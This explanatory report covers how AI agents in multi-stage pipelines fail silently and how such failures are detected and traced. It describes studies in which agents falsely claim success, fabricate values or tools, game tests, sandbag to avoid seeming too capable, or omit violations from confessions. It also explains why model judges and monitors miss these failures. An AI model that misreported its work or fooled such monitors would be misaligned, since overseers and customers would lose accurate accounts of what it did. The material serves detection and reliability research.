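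The difference may be whether the error is visible in the tool's result. A result such as "#Zx!!" is clearly wrong, and so is a negative stock count, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues give as an example of bad data. A prompt can direct the model's attention to such signs. But when a tool returns half the rows, or a price that is 30% too high, the result may show no sign of a problem. To detect the error, the model would need a second source or some knowledge of what the result should be.

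### Whether reasoning helps

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they act. Kaynar and colleagues found that this protects against fabrication, while Kraishan found that reasoning models reacted to fewer failures. A third study, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found that reasoning makes models more likely to invent tools. The three differ in what they compared and measured:

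| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Four models with and without written reasoning | Final answer against the known truth | Fabrication in 17.3% of runs instead of 25.6% |
| Kraishan | Reasoning and standard versions from three model families | Whether the agent's text treats the result as a problem | Reactions 9.3 percentage points less frequent |
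| Yin and colleagues | Small Qwen and Llama models with and without added reasoning | Whether the model invents or misuses a tool when the right one is missing | More invention and misuse in every pair |

The first two results can both be true. Kraishan's measure depends on what the agent writes, so an agent that detects a problem and silently works around it counts as having missed it. Reasoning models may silently work around problems more often. They changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than the standard versions. However, under a quiet failure, an agent that continues with its plan also counts as having changed its action. The two groups recovered about equally often.

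The studies also make different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning, while two of Kraishan's three pairs are separately trained models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which may differ in other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in both studies. Kaynar and colleagues found that it fabricated more often without written reasoning. Kraishan found that it reacted to fewer failures with reasoning than without (82.0% against 88.2%), but this difference disappeared in one of the study's analyses.

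Yin and colleagues studied a different error, which occurs when a model has no suitable tool to call. In one experiment, they separated the effect of reasoning from that of other training by training a small Qwen model to use tools, once with a reasoning step and once without. When no tool was available, the model invented one in 34.8% of cases before training, 41.4% after training without reasoning and 90.2% after training with it.

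The first measure matters most to the insurer because a wrong final answer leads to a wrong payment. On that measure, keeping written reasoning on is the better choice. Kraishan's results suggest that a reasoning model may not mention the problems it encounters.

### Training a model to report on itself

OpenAI has tried to train models to report on their own answers, whereas prompts and checks work on a finished model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a *confession*, a second output that the model produces on request after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

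*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) uses a hard programming task to explain why training models to confess might work. Suppose an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so training favors the trick. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, training favors an honest confession.

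OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all cases, not of violations. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of all cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

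According to OpenAI, most missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This seriously limits the use of confessions in pipelines, because silent ingestion is a mistake the model doesn't notice. If asked about claim 4417, the extraction stage would probably report that it had read the amount as instructed. Confessions seem better suited to cases where the model has some evidence of the problem, such as when it receives an error and invents a value anyway. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports a test of this.

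The January follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved round of training. After training, the model was more likely to admit that bad behaviour had broken a specific instruction. Results got worse on one test, which checks whether a model deliberately gives wrong answers to avoid seeming too capable. In most missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer honestly only the questions people know to ask.

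### Which models the results cover

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash; a smaller set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a reasoning and a standard version |
| Zhu, Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron Super 3, Amazon Nova Micro, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B |

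Many of these models are small or old, and companies had released stronger ones by October 2026, so the rates can't be applied to current systems. The difference between declared and undeclared failures is more likely to persist, because ToolMaze found it in newer models too. Under the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when there was no fault, 49% when there was a temporary explicit error, and about 6% when there was temporary bad data with no error. However, ToolMaze measures recovery, and a model that fails to recover may still report the failure honestly.

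Newer models aren't always more honest under pressure. In the forced-choice experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest false-success rate under ordinary instructions, at 34.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, at 6.0%. The evidence contract reduced these rates to 0.0% and 0.5%, respectively.

An insurer can run the same kind of experiment on its own pipeline whenever it changes a model or a prompt. It would replace the policy lookup's response in turn with an error, an empty result, a placeholder and only half the rows, and compare the draft decisions with the known correct ones. Sethi and colleagues suggest a more lasting fix, which they have not yet tested, in which a program turns each tool's unusable results into explicit errors before the model sees them. The program could recognise a placeholder or an empty field, and could detect missing rows if the database also supplied a count.

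## Detecting failures that nothing reported

An agent can end a run by saying that a refund is on its way when no refund exists, with no error in its trace. Better instructions make such false successes rarer but don't eliminate them, so something other than the agent has to detect those that remain. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how common false successes are and how well other programs can detect them from the record of a run.

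### How often agents claim success falsely

The larger of Advani's two data sets has 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. Eight models took part, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Advani established the truth about each run in two steps:

1. **State.** The benchmark defines the correct final state of the database for every task, and a program compares the actual state with it. By this test 1,730 runs failed.
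2. **Message.** A search for set phrases sorted the failed runs by the agent's last message. "Successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission. Messages with both or neither were ambiguous.

A human reader agreed with the phrase search on 91.5% of 200 failed runs.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
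|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently. Advani suggests that this may suppress false claims, but treats it as a hypothesis because only one domain has this feature, and it had just 15 false successes. The phrase list may also fit telecoms less well, since several of its phrases concern refunds, bookings and orders. But even if every ambiguous telecoms message were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half that of the other two domains.

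The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The second data set has 1,879 failed runs of coding agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. The agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field when it finishes, so no phrase search is needed. In 75.8% of these runs, the agent had written "success". Advani left out two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome.

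The AppWorld models, which include GPT-4o, are old, but the problem persists in newer systems. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents that write code to control robots. Three configurations falsely claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks working on security tasks.

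### Why model judges did poorly

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second model, a *judge*, read each run and rate whether the agent completed the task. Advani scored the judges by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

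Advani tried five judge models with five prompts each. The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's final message removed. Sonnet reached 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

Advani attributes this to judges relying on confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that ended in a claim of success than for runs that ended in an admission of failure. Some of that gap is reasonable, because an agent that admits it could not process a refund has plainly failed. The closing message also can't be the whole explanation, since removing it raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640.

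The best judge's score of only 0.54 on AppWorld is weak evidence against judges, because the test contained false successes and honest failures but no true successes. A perfect judge would answer "not completed" for every run, so all runs would receive the same score and the judge would get 0.5.

### Word counts and their limits

A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It counts the words and word pairs in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare across runs, and learns from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. It reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. It checks a run in about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a judge.

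A similar program reached 0.95 on AppWorld by counting the agent's calls to the apps. Runs that mostly read data and changed nothing before claiming success were the most suspicious. An insurer needs to separate false successes from true ones, but this program too only had to separate false successes from failures the agent had admitted, which the agent's status field already does.

Part of the 0.83 may come from recognising the domain. Telecoms supplied 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones, so a program that only recognised telecoms conversations would score about 0.71. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they scored between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. The insurer would need another way to find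 the first 50 false successes.

Advani also compared the two methods as filters for human review. When each flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes made up about 45% of its test runs, against about 7% of the classifier's, as estimated from the published figures. At a 45% rate, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. It is fairer to compare each method with flagging runs at random. The classifier found about seven times as many false successes as random flagging would, and the judge about 1.3 times as many.

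### What a flag is worth

Half of the runs that the classifier flagged at the 10% setting were fine. The same thing happens at the insurer. Suppose a detector has 80% *recall*, meaning that it flags 80% of the wrong claims, and falsely flags 5% of the correct ones. On an ordinary night with 490 wrong claims among 10,000, it flags

490 × 0.80 = 392 wrong claims and 9,510 × 0.05 ≈ 476 correct ones.

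Only 45% of the 868 flags are right, and 98 wrong claims get through. At five minutes a claim, clerks would need 72 hours to review one night's flags. The rarer the errors, the worse this gets:

| Wrong claims in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 5% | 392 | 476 | 45% |
| 490 | 1% | 392 | 95 | 80% |
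| 100 | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 5% | 8 | 500 | 2% |

A second detector of the same quality helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the insurer reviews every claim that either detector flags, it misses only about 20 wrong claims, but false alarms rise to about 927. If it reviews only claims that both flag, its clerks see 314 wrong claims and 24 correct ones.

Neither calculation holds for two copies of the same model with the same prompt. Both copies miss the same 98 claims and raise the same 476 false alarms, so the insurer pays for a second copy that detects nothing new. Most real pairs fall between identical and independent errors, because an unusual claim is likely to cause errors in both detectors.

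### Looking for faults in telemetry

A judge mostly reads what an agent wrote. *Telemetry* (the timings, statuses, calls and outputs in a trace) contains other evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested how well language models can use it. They inserted ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications and removed every sign of the insertion from the traces. This gave 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones.

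The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, where guessing would give about 9%. It picked the right component in 31%, and got both right in 22%. Its results depended on whether the trace contained an explicit error:

| Fault | True fault among the model's top three guesses |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 of 25 |
| Request to another agent times out | 23 of 25 |
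| Tool is 15 seconds slow | 11 of 25 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | 10 of 25 |
| Tool output is corrupted | 4 of 25 |
| Agent repeats the same call | 2 of 25 |
| Safety check approves a forbidden request | 1 of 25 |

The model recognised 22 of the 25 clean traces as clean. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, recognised one.

Naming a fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these figures probably understate how often the models would have raised a useful alarm. The repeated calls should have been easy to identify, because the input included a count of identical calls. A few lines of code could check that count, but they would need an exception for normal polling, because the framework made 1,591 identical polls in one trace.

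Zhang and colleagues also gave models a clean trace of the same task for comparison. For Qwen3-14B, this raised detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It didn't help detect the bypassed safety check, because an approval looks the same whether or not it is justified.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a statistical monitor that needs no examples of failure:

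1. **Learn.** From healthy runs, the monitor learns to predict the measurements of the next step, such as its wording, duration and tool use.
2. **Compare.** During a live run, it calculates how far each step departs from the prediction.
3. **Add up.** It subtracts a fixed allowance from each departure and adds the rest to a running total, which never falls below zero.
4. **Alarm.** It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit set from healthy runs.

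The running total can reveal a slow drift in which no single step looks odd. Suppose each step after a fault deviates by 1.5, the allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 4. The total grows by 1 per step and passes the limit at the fifth step. If the run ends after three steps, there is no alarm.

The monitor did poorly on short runs. On a benchmark built by other researchers, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong. Set to allow 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures, no better than flagging runs at random. It also depended on the model whose runs it was trained on. When Dubey moved it from a Qwen model to a Llama model on the same task, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs until he retrained it. The insurer's five-stage runs are also short, and the monitor would need retraining after every change of model.

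Dubey compared the monitor with ordinary code that checks the answer against the tool results, much as Kaynar and colleagues did:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 17% |
| Recalculating the stated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculating, and checking that the agent made every required call | 96% | 0 of 63 |

The code did well because it could recalculate the totals in the answers and because somebody had listed the required calls. Most judgements about a claim are harder to specify.

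In Dubey's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash served as a judge that complemented the monitor. The judge caught every run in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of the runs with corrupted content, all of which the monitor caught.

### Checking the stored result

Advani's ground truth came from the database, and a live pipeline can use the same kind of evidence. *StateAct* (2026) describes an agent for office software whose work must pass a separate check before it counts as finished. The checker has access to the original instruction and the machine, but not the agent's plan, messages or reasons for stopping, so a persuasive account can't influence it. It looks for the result in the saved file or database and rejects evidence from a side file that the agent created. After a rejection, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix the problem.

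*Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a checker that uses fresh screenshots to confirm that the intended change is visible and that fields the agent should have left alone still show the same values. A value that was already there doesn't count as a change. Screenshots work with any program, but a screen may show a value that the program hasn't saved. *StateAct* avoids this problem by reading the stored data.

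If the posting stage reported that it had paid claim 5120, the insurer's checker would look in the ledger for exactly one new payment of €640 and confirm that the customer's bank details had not changed. This check catches a false report of success but not a wrong decision. Claim 4417, for example, passes because the ledger contains the refusal that the draft decision stage ordered. The checker also needs to interpret the instruction independently, because if it uses the same model as the agent, both may misunderstand an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

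### Shapes, ranges and missing events

A *schema check* tests whether data has the right form, such as whether a date is a real date. Dubey's version compares each tool result with the forms the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of runs with corrupted content, nearly always within one step. It misses any wrong value that has the right form, such as an incorrect amount of €1.84.

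With a *range check*, an insurer whose past water damage claims ran from €50 to €50,000 can hold back any amount outside those limits. But if a €60,000 flood repair is printed as "60.000,00" and misread as €60, the misread amount passes the check. Range checks assume that errors produce unusual values and that the past claims used to set the limits were correct. A schema check and a range check on the same field are also far from independent, since both use only the extracted amount, not the invoice.

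A stage that never runs produces no value to check, so the insurer also needs alerts for expected events that did not happen. The simplest is an alert for a missing heartbeat. Heartbeats should show that useful work is getting done. In the Azure incident described by Huang and colleagues, they continued after the machines had lost their network connection. The posting stage could send a heartbeat after every thousand ledger entries, and a monitor would page an engineer if the tenth had not arrived by 5 a.m. The monitor would run on a different machine, because one crash could otherwise stop both it and the posting stage.

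Some expected events occur irregularly, so their absence doesn't always indicate a failure. Suppose a fraud check flags an average of five claims a night, independently of one another. The chance of a night with no flags is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, so one such night is worth investigating. If the average is one claim a night, 37% of nights have no flags, and the insurer would need five in a row for equally strong evidence. If claims almost never break the rule being checked, a night with no flags is almost no evidence of a failure.

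### A second computation

Another way to find wrong values is to compute them twice and compare the results. Suppose two programs each misread the amount on 1% of 10,000 invoices. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 198 invoices and both misread about one. Clerks can check the invoices where the programs disagree against the originals.

If the programs share half of their errors and make the same mistake each time, 50 of the 100 wrong amounts pass as confirmed. If the second program is a copy of the first, all 100 pass. For claim 4417, the second program could be a short one that works out the number format from the whole invoice. Comparison works better for amounts than for text, because two correct refusal letters may have almost no sentences in common.

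Processors can also return wrong results without an error, which Meta (2025) calls silent data corruption (SDC). *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35 million GPU-hours of monitored language model training at ByteDance. GPUs are the processors that do most AI computing. The team found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible training failure. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one detected incident about every eight days. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught two of eight machines with known faults, but all eight had passed an earlier screening, which makes the tests look worse. None of the team's own methods caught all eight on its own. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from ByteDance, describes finding such GPUs by running the same training step on two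 groups of processors and comparing the results bit by bit. Only 25% of the defects studied were found before the GPUs went into service. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), from Google, reports that at least ten times as many defective chips escape manufacturing tests as the industry aims for.

### Estimating the errors that both checks missed

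Two checks can also show roughly how many errors neither has found. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. Suppose one check finds 300 wrong claims and another finds 200, all confirmed by clerks, with 120 claims on both lists. The second check found 120 of the first one's 300, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all errors, its 200 finds imply a total of

300 × 200 / 120 = 500.

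Together the checks found 300 + 200 − 120 = 380 different wrong claims, so about 120 of the estimated 500 remain undetected. Chance alone could shift the estimated total by about 45 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent and that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose another 400 claims are wrong in a way that neither check can detect, because both rely on the extracted amount. The counts are still 300, 200 and 120, so the estimate is still 500, but the true total is 900. The estimate is too low when the checks tend to find the same errors, and too high when they look for different things. If one check examines amounts and the other dates, and only ten claims appear on both lists, the formula gives 6,000.

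### Reading a random sample

People can find errors that no rule anticipated, and they found most of the silent failures in Wu's system. A random sample turns their reading into a measurement. Suppose clerks compare 300 randomly chosen claims with the original documents and find no errors. If 1% of all claims were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The insurer can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but it can't rule out nearly 100 wrong claims a night. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. To lower the limit to 0.1%, clerks would have to read 3,000 claims without finding an error. By the same rule, Dubey's result of no false alarms in 63 healthy runs is consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%, while none in 1,825 puts the limit at about 0.16%.

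The 1% limit holds only if clerks notice every error. If they notice 70% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.4%. A clerk who sees the pipeline's amount first may misread the invoice as matching it, so clerks should write down the amount they read on the invoice before seeing the pipeline's.

The sampled claims also have to be independent of one another, and claims from a single night aren't. If a bad edit spoils every claim on one night in a hundred, checking 300 claims from a single night has a 1% chance of revealing the problem. Checking three claims a night for 100 nights takes the same effort and has a 63% chance of including a bad night, on which all three would be wrong.

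Sampling can also measure what a detector misses. Of the 9,132 claims that the detector above doesn't flag, 98 are wrong, so a random sample of 300 of them would contain about three errors. If clerks reviewed only flagged claims, they would never see those errors and might conclude that the detector catches everything.

### Planted faults

A detector may raise no alarms because the system is healthy or because the detector is broken. Planting a known fault distinguishes the two cases, and Wu found the 67 empty checks this way.

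Planted faults also show how sensitive a working detector is. Lei and colleagues inserted small numerical errors into training calculations and compared two versions of one of their checks that differed only in the precision of their sums. The high-precision version caught 98% of errors of a typical size, while the low-precision version caught none and performed comparably only when the errors were roughly 10,000 times larger.

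The insurer could run such a test every night:

1. **Prepare.** Staff take 100 old claims whose correct outcome they know and put one error into each, such as a shifted decimal point or the wrong policy.
2. **Mix.** They add these to the night's real claims, together with some unaltered old ones to measure false alarms. Nothing in the data that the detector reads marks them as tests.
3. **Block.** A separate list stops the posting stage from paying them or sending letters.
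4. **Count.** In the morning, staff count how many of the 100 the detector flagged.

If the detector flagged 80 of 100 planted errors, its recall on such errors is about 80%, give or take eight percentage points. If it also flagged 392 real claims that clerks confirmed as wrong, the total number of wrong real claims is about 392 / 0.80 = 490.

Staff who test a detector by planting faults must confirm that each fault took effect. Otherwise, they will record a miss when there was nothing to detect. Zhang and colleagues compared every faulty trace with a clean one to confirm that the fault had left evidence, and fixed the insertion when it had not.

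The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant the errors they have thought of, and they build detectors for the same ones. If the detector catches 80% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, the 392 confirmed claims imply a total of 784 instead of 490. The insurer can narrow this gap by also planting errors found through customer complaints or random samples, including copies of claim 4417. If the detector flags none of the 100 planted errors one night, staff know by morning that it has stopped working.

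## Finding the step that caused a failure

A flag on a claim shows that something went wrong, but not where. *Failure attribution* is the task of identifying which agent or stage caused a run to fail, and at which step it made the decisive error.

### The decisive error

Most work on the subject uses a definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, wrote down along with a benchmark named Who&When. Let τ be the recorded run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*. Replace it with a correct action, leave everything before it unchanged, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Call the resulting run τ′(i, t). The mistake is a *decisive error* if

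Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(i, t)) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

For example, claim 6208 is for a roof that a storm damaged on 3 April. The invoice gives the date as "03/04/2026", and cover began on 15 March. The customer should receive €900.

| Step | What happened | What a correct action would have changed | Decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scan | Read "03/04/2026" correctly | No mistake to correct | No |
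| 2. Extraction | Passed on 4 March | With 3 April, the customer gets €900 | Yes |
| 3. Policy lookup | Fetched the right policy | No mistake to correct | No |
| 4. Draft decision | Approved €900 without comparing the dates | It refuses the claim, and the customer still gets nothing | No |
| 5. Posting | The ledger rejected the payment because the loss came before cover began | No mistake to correct | No |

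The only error message in the trace comes from the posting step, three steps after the misreading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error confuses the step where a failure was detected with the step that caused it.

### Three ways to read a log

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of these systems to suit a given task, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that browse the web and work with files. Some of these have 130 steps.

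Three experts divided the runs among themselves and labelled each one with the agent and step they held responsible for the failure, and a reason. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed those until all three agreed. Then they checked one another's work. The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. The experts did not correct the steps and rerun the systems, so the labels are judgements about what a correction would have achieved.

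Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the same agents and steps in three ways:

- **Whole log.** The model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- **Halving.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
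|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These figures are averages over runs with the correct answer to the task and runs without it. The two best figures, 53.5% and 14.2%, come from different methods. A model that has read the whole log can compare the agents, but it named the right step less often than random guessing would.

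On the longest Magentic-One runs, with 93 steps or more, all three methods' accuracy at identifying the decisive step fell to nearly zero. They were more useful for narrowing the search. The whole-log method came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of the Magentic-One runs. GPT-4o found 12.3% of the decisive steps in these runs when it first named an agent from the whole log and then went through only that agent's steps, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone. This combination used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

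### What an output-only log leaves out

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote, but not the instructions and messages they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the runs. For claim 6208, such a log would show the date that the extraction step passed on, but not an instruction to read the month first.

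Chen, Wang and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems, with every input, the agents' settings and a working copy of the system. A model that could search these complete traces identified the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and settings, the figures were 54% and 17%. The paper reports a 76% improvement for steps, which is a relative gain equal to 13 percentage points.

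Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%. If the insurer used OpenTelemetry's default settings, which omit the inputs, its logs would lack much of what an engineer needs to find the step that caused a failure.

### Training a tracer, filtering steps and following the error

Labelling by hand is slow, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, generated labelled failures automatically. They did this in two ways:

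1. **Repair a failed run.** A model that knows the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system continues from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on. The first correction that leads to success marks the decisive error.
2. **Break a successful run.** A program corrupts one step of a run that had succeeded. If the run now fails, the corrupted step is the decisive error.

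A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on more than 2,000 labelled runs, found 32% of the decisive steps on the Who&When benchmark.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, which shortens the log before a model reads it. A neural network learns from successful runs what normal steps look like, then scores each step of a failed run by how badly it reconstructs that step. It passes on the most unusual 20% of steps, along with those directly before and after them in the chain of calls. Adding this filter improved all six methods tested, by an average of 11.2 percentage points for identifying the agent responsible and 7.7 for identifying the step. The filter could still miss an error like the one in claim 6208, because the date 4 March does not look unusual.

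EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied information to it. A model then goes forwards through those steps and marks where an error entered and where later steps passed it on or corrected it. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. A model then picks, from at most four candidates, the one whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run. For claim 6208, EMFA would trace the ledger's rejection back through the approved payment to the extracted date.

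EMFA did best with GPT-4o, finding 50% of the decisive steps in the short runs, compared with about 40% with each of three newer models. Its instructions may suit GPT-4o better, so the insurer could not assume that EMFA would match its published accuracy with another model.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) follows similar links with a program that finds handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or identifiers that recur in different steps. The program then gives a model the linked steps in a single call. In each of the four main tests, it used 66% to 90% fewer tokens than the most accurate competing method.

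### The best results so far

The table gives the strongest published figures for each test set. CORRECT compares a run with patterns from earlier errors, while RAFFLES analyses the run in several rounds. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced RCTA and a test set of much longer runs. RCTA checks whether an agent introduced an error or followed an instruction that already contained it.

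| Test set | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Best of the three original methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | AgenTracer | 63.6% | 32.1% |
| Who&When | EMFA | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Who&When | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Who&When | CORRECT with the DuoTrace filter | **72.3%** | **50.0%** |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Searching the trace, then rerunning | **66.7%** | **33.3%** |
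| LongRCA Bench, 1,140 runs | RCTA | 51.1% | **24.1%** |
| LongRCA Bench | RAFFLES with GLM-5.3-Flash | **54.2%** | 21.8% |

Only rows with the same test set are comparable, and even those comparisons are imperfect. The EMFA figures weight the two groups of runs by size, whereas the first row weights them equally. CoLFA, unlike EMFA, also had the correct answers to the Who&When tasks. The gap between 46.7% and 50.0% is six runs.

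The set-up can affect the results more than the method does. ECHO, an older method, found about 27% of the decisive steps according to Liao and colleagues' figures, 36% in the DuoTrace tests, and 44% when Luo and colleagues ran it with GLM-5.3-Flash.

Newer models help on short runs. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log and the correct answer, it identified the right step in 28% of all Who&When runs, up from about 10% for GPT-4o under similar conditions. Sonnet's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs was only 3%.

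LongRCA Bench shows how hard it is to find the decisive error in long runs. Its runs average 156 steps, and half continue for at least 48 steps after that error. RCTA scores 51.1% at identifying the agent at fault, only 10.8 points above the 40.3% that would come from always naming the agent most often at fault in each of the five data sources.

People find the task difficult too. When two annotators independently labelled the same long run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Suppose each annotator independently finds the reference step with probability *p*, and two wrong choices never coincide. Then

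p² = 0.403, so p ≈ 0.63.

On these assumptions, a person working alone would score about 63% on the test where RCTA scored 24%. Two experts settled the disagreements before the benchmark's release, but other answers may still be defensible in some cases.

### Several steps can qualify

Suppose the insurer gives the draft decision stage a third option, to refer a doubtful claim to a clerk. The correct action at step 4 for claim 6208 is now to refer it, because the loss seems to predate the cover. The clerk reads the invoice, sees a European address and pays €900. Correcting step 4 now prevents the failure, just as correcting step 2 does.

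The benchmarks resolve such cases differently:

| Rule | Decisive error in claim 6208 |
|---|---|
| Who&When: the earliest mistake whose correction rescues the run | Extraction |
| TraceElephant: the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable | Draft decision, if checking dates is part of its job |
| LongRCA Bench: the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, including one in an instruction | Extraction, or an agent that told it to read the month first |

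*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) also defines the decisive error as the one after which failure is inevitable. A method's score on one benchmark therefore doesn't show how well it would do under another benchmark's definition.

The rules also lead to different repairs. Improving the extraction stage prevents misread dates, while improving the check at the draft decision stage could catch other impossible dates as well. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes returning a set of plausible errors with reasons instead of a single error. For the insurer, a list with both stages would be more useful than either stage alone.

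Model judges also disagree about causes. In *MAESTRO* (2026), judges given the same final response and correct answer sometimes assigned the failure to different detailed categories.

### Reruns that turn out differently

The definition assumes that a corrected run either succeeds or fails, but a rerun can turn out differently even if nobody changes anything. Setting a model's temperature to 0 is meant to make it always choose its most likely next token. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that hosted models vary even at this setting, because rounding differences depend on how many requests the server processes together. A local model that handled one request at a time from a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

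One successful rerun is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a failed run has a 30% chance of succeeding when it restarts unchanged from any of its first three steps. An engineer makes a harmless change to each step in turn, reruns the system once each time and stops at the first success. The chance of wrongly blaming one of these three steps is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

AgenTracer also tries one repair at each step of a failed run and stops at the first success, so its training labels may be biased towards early steps.

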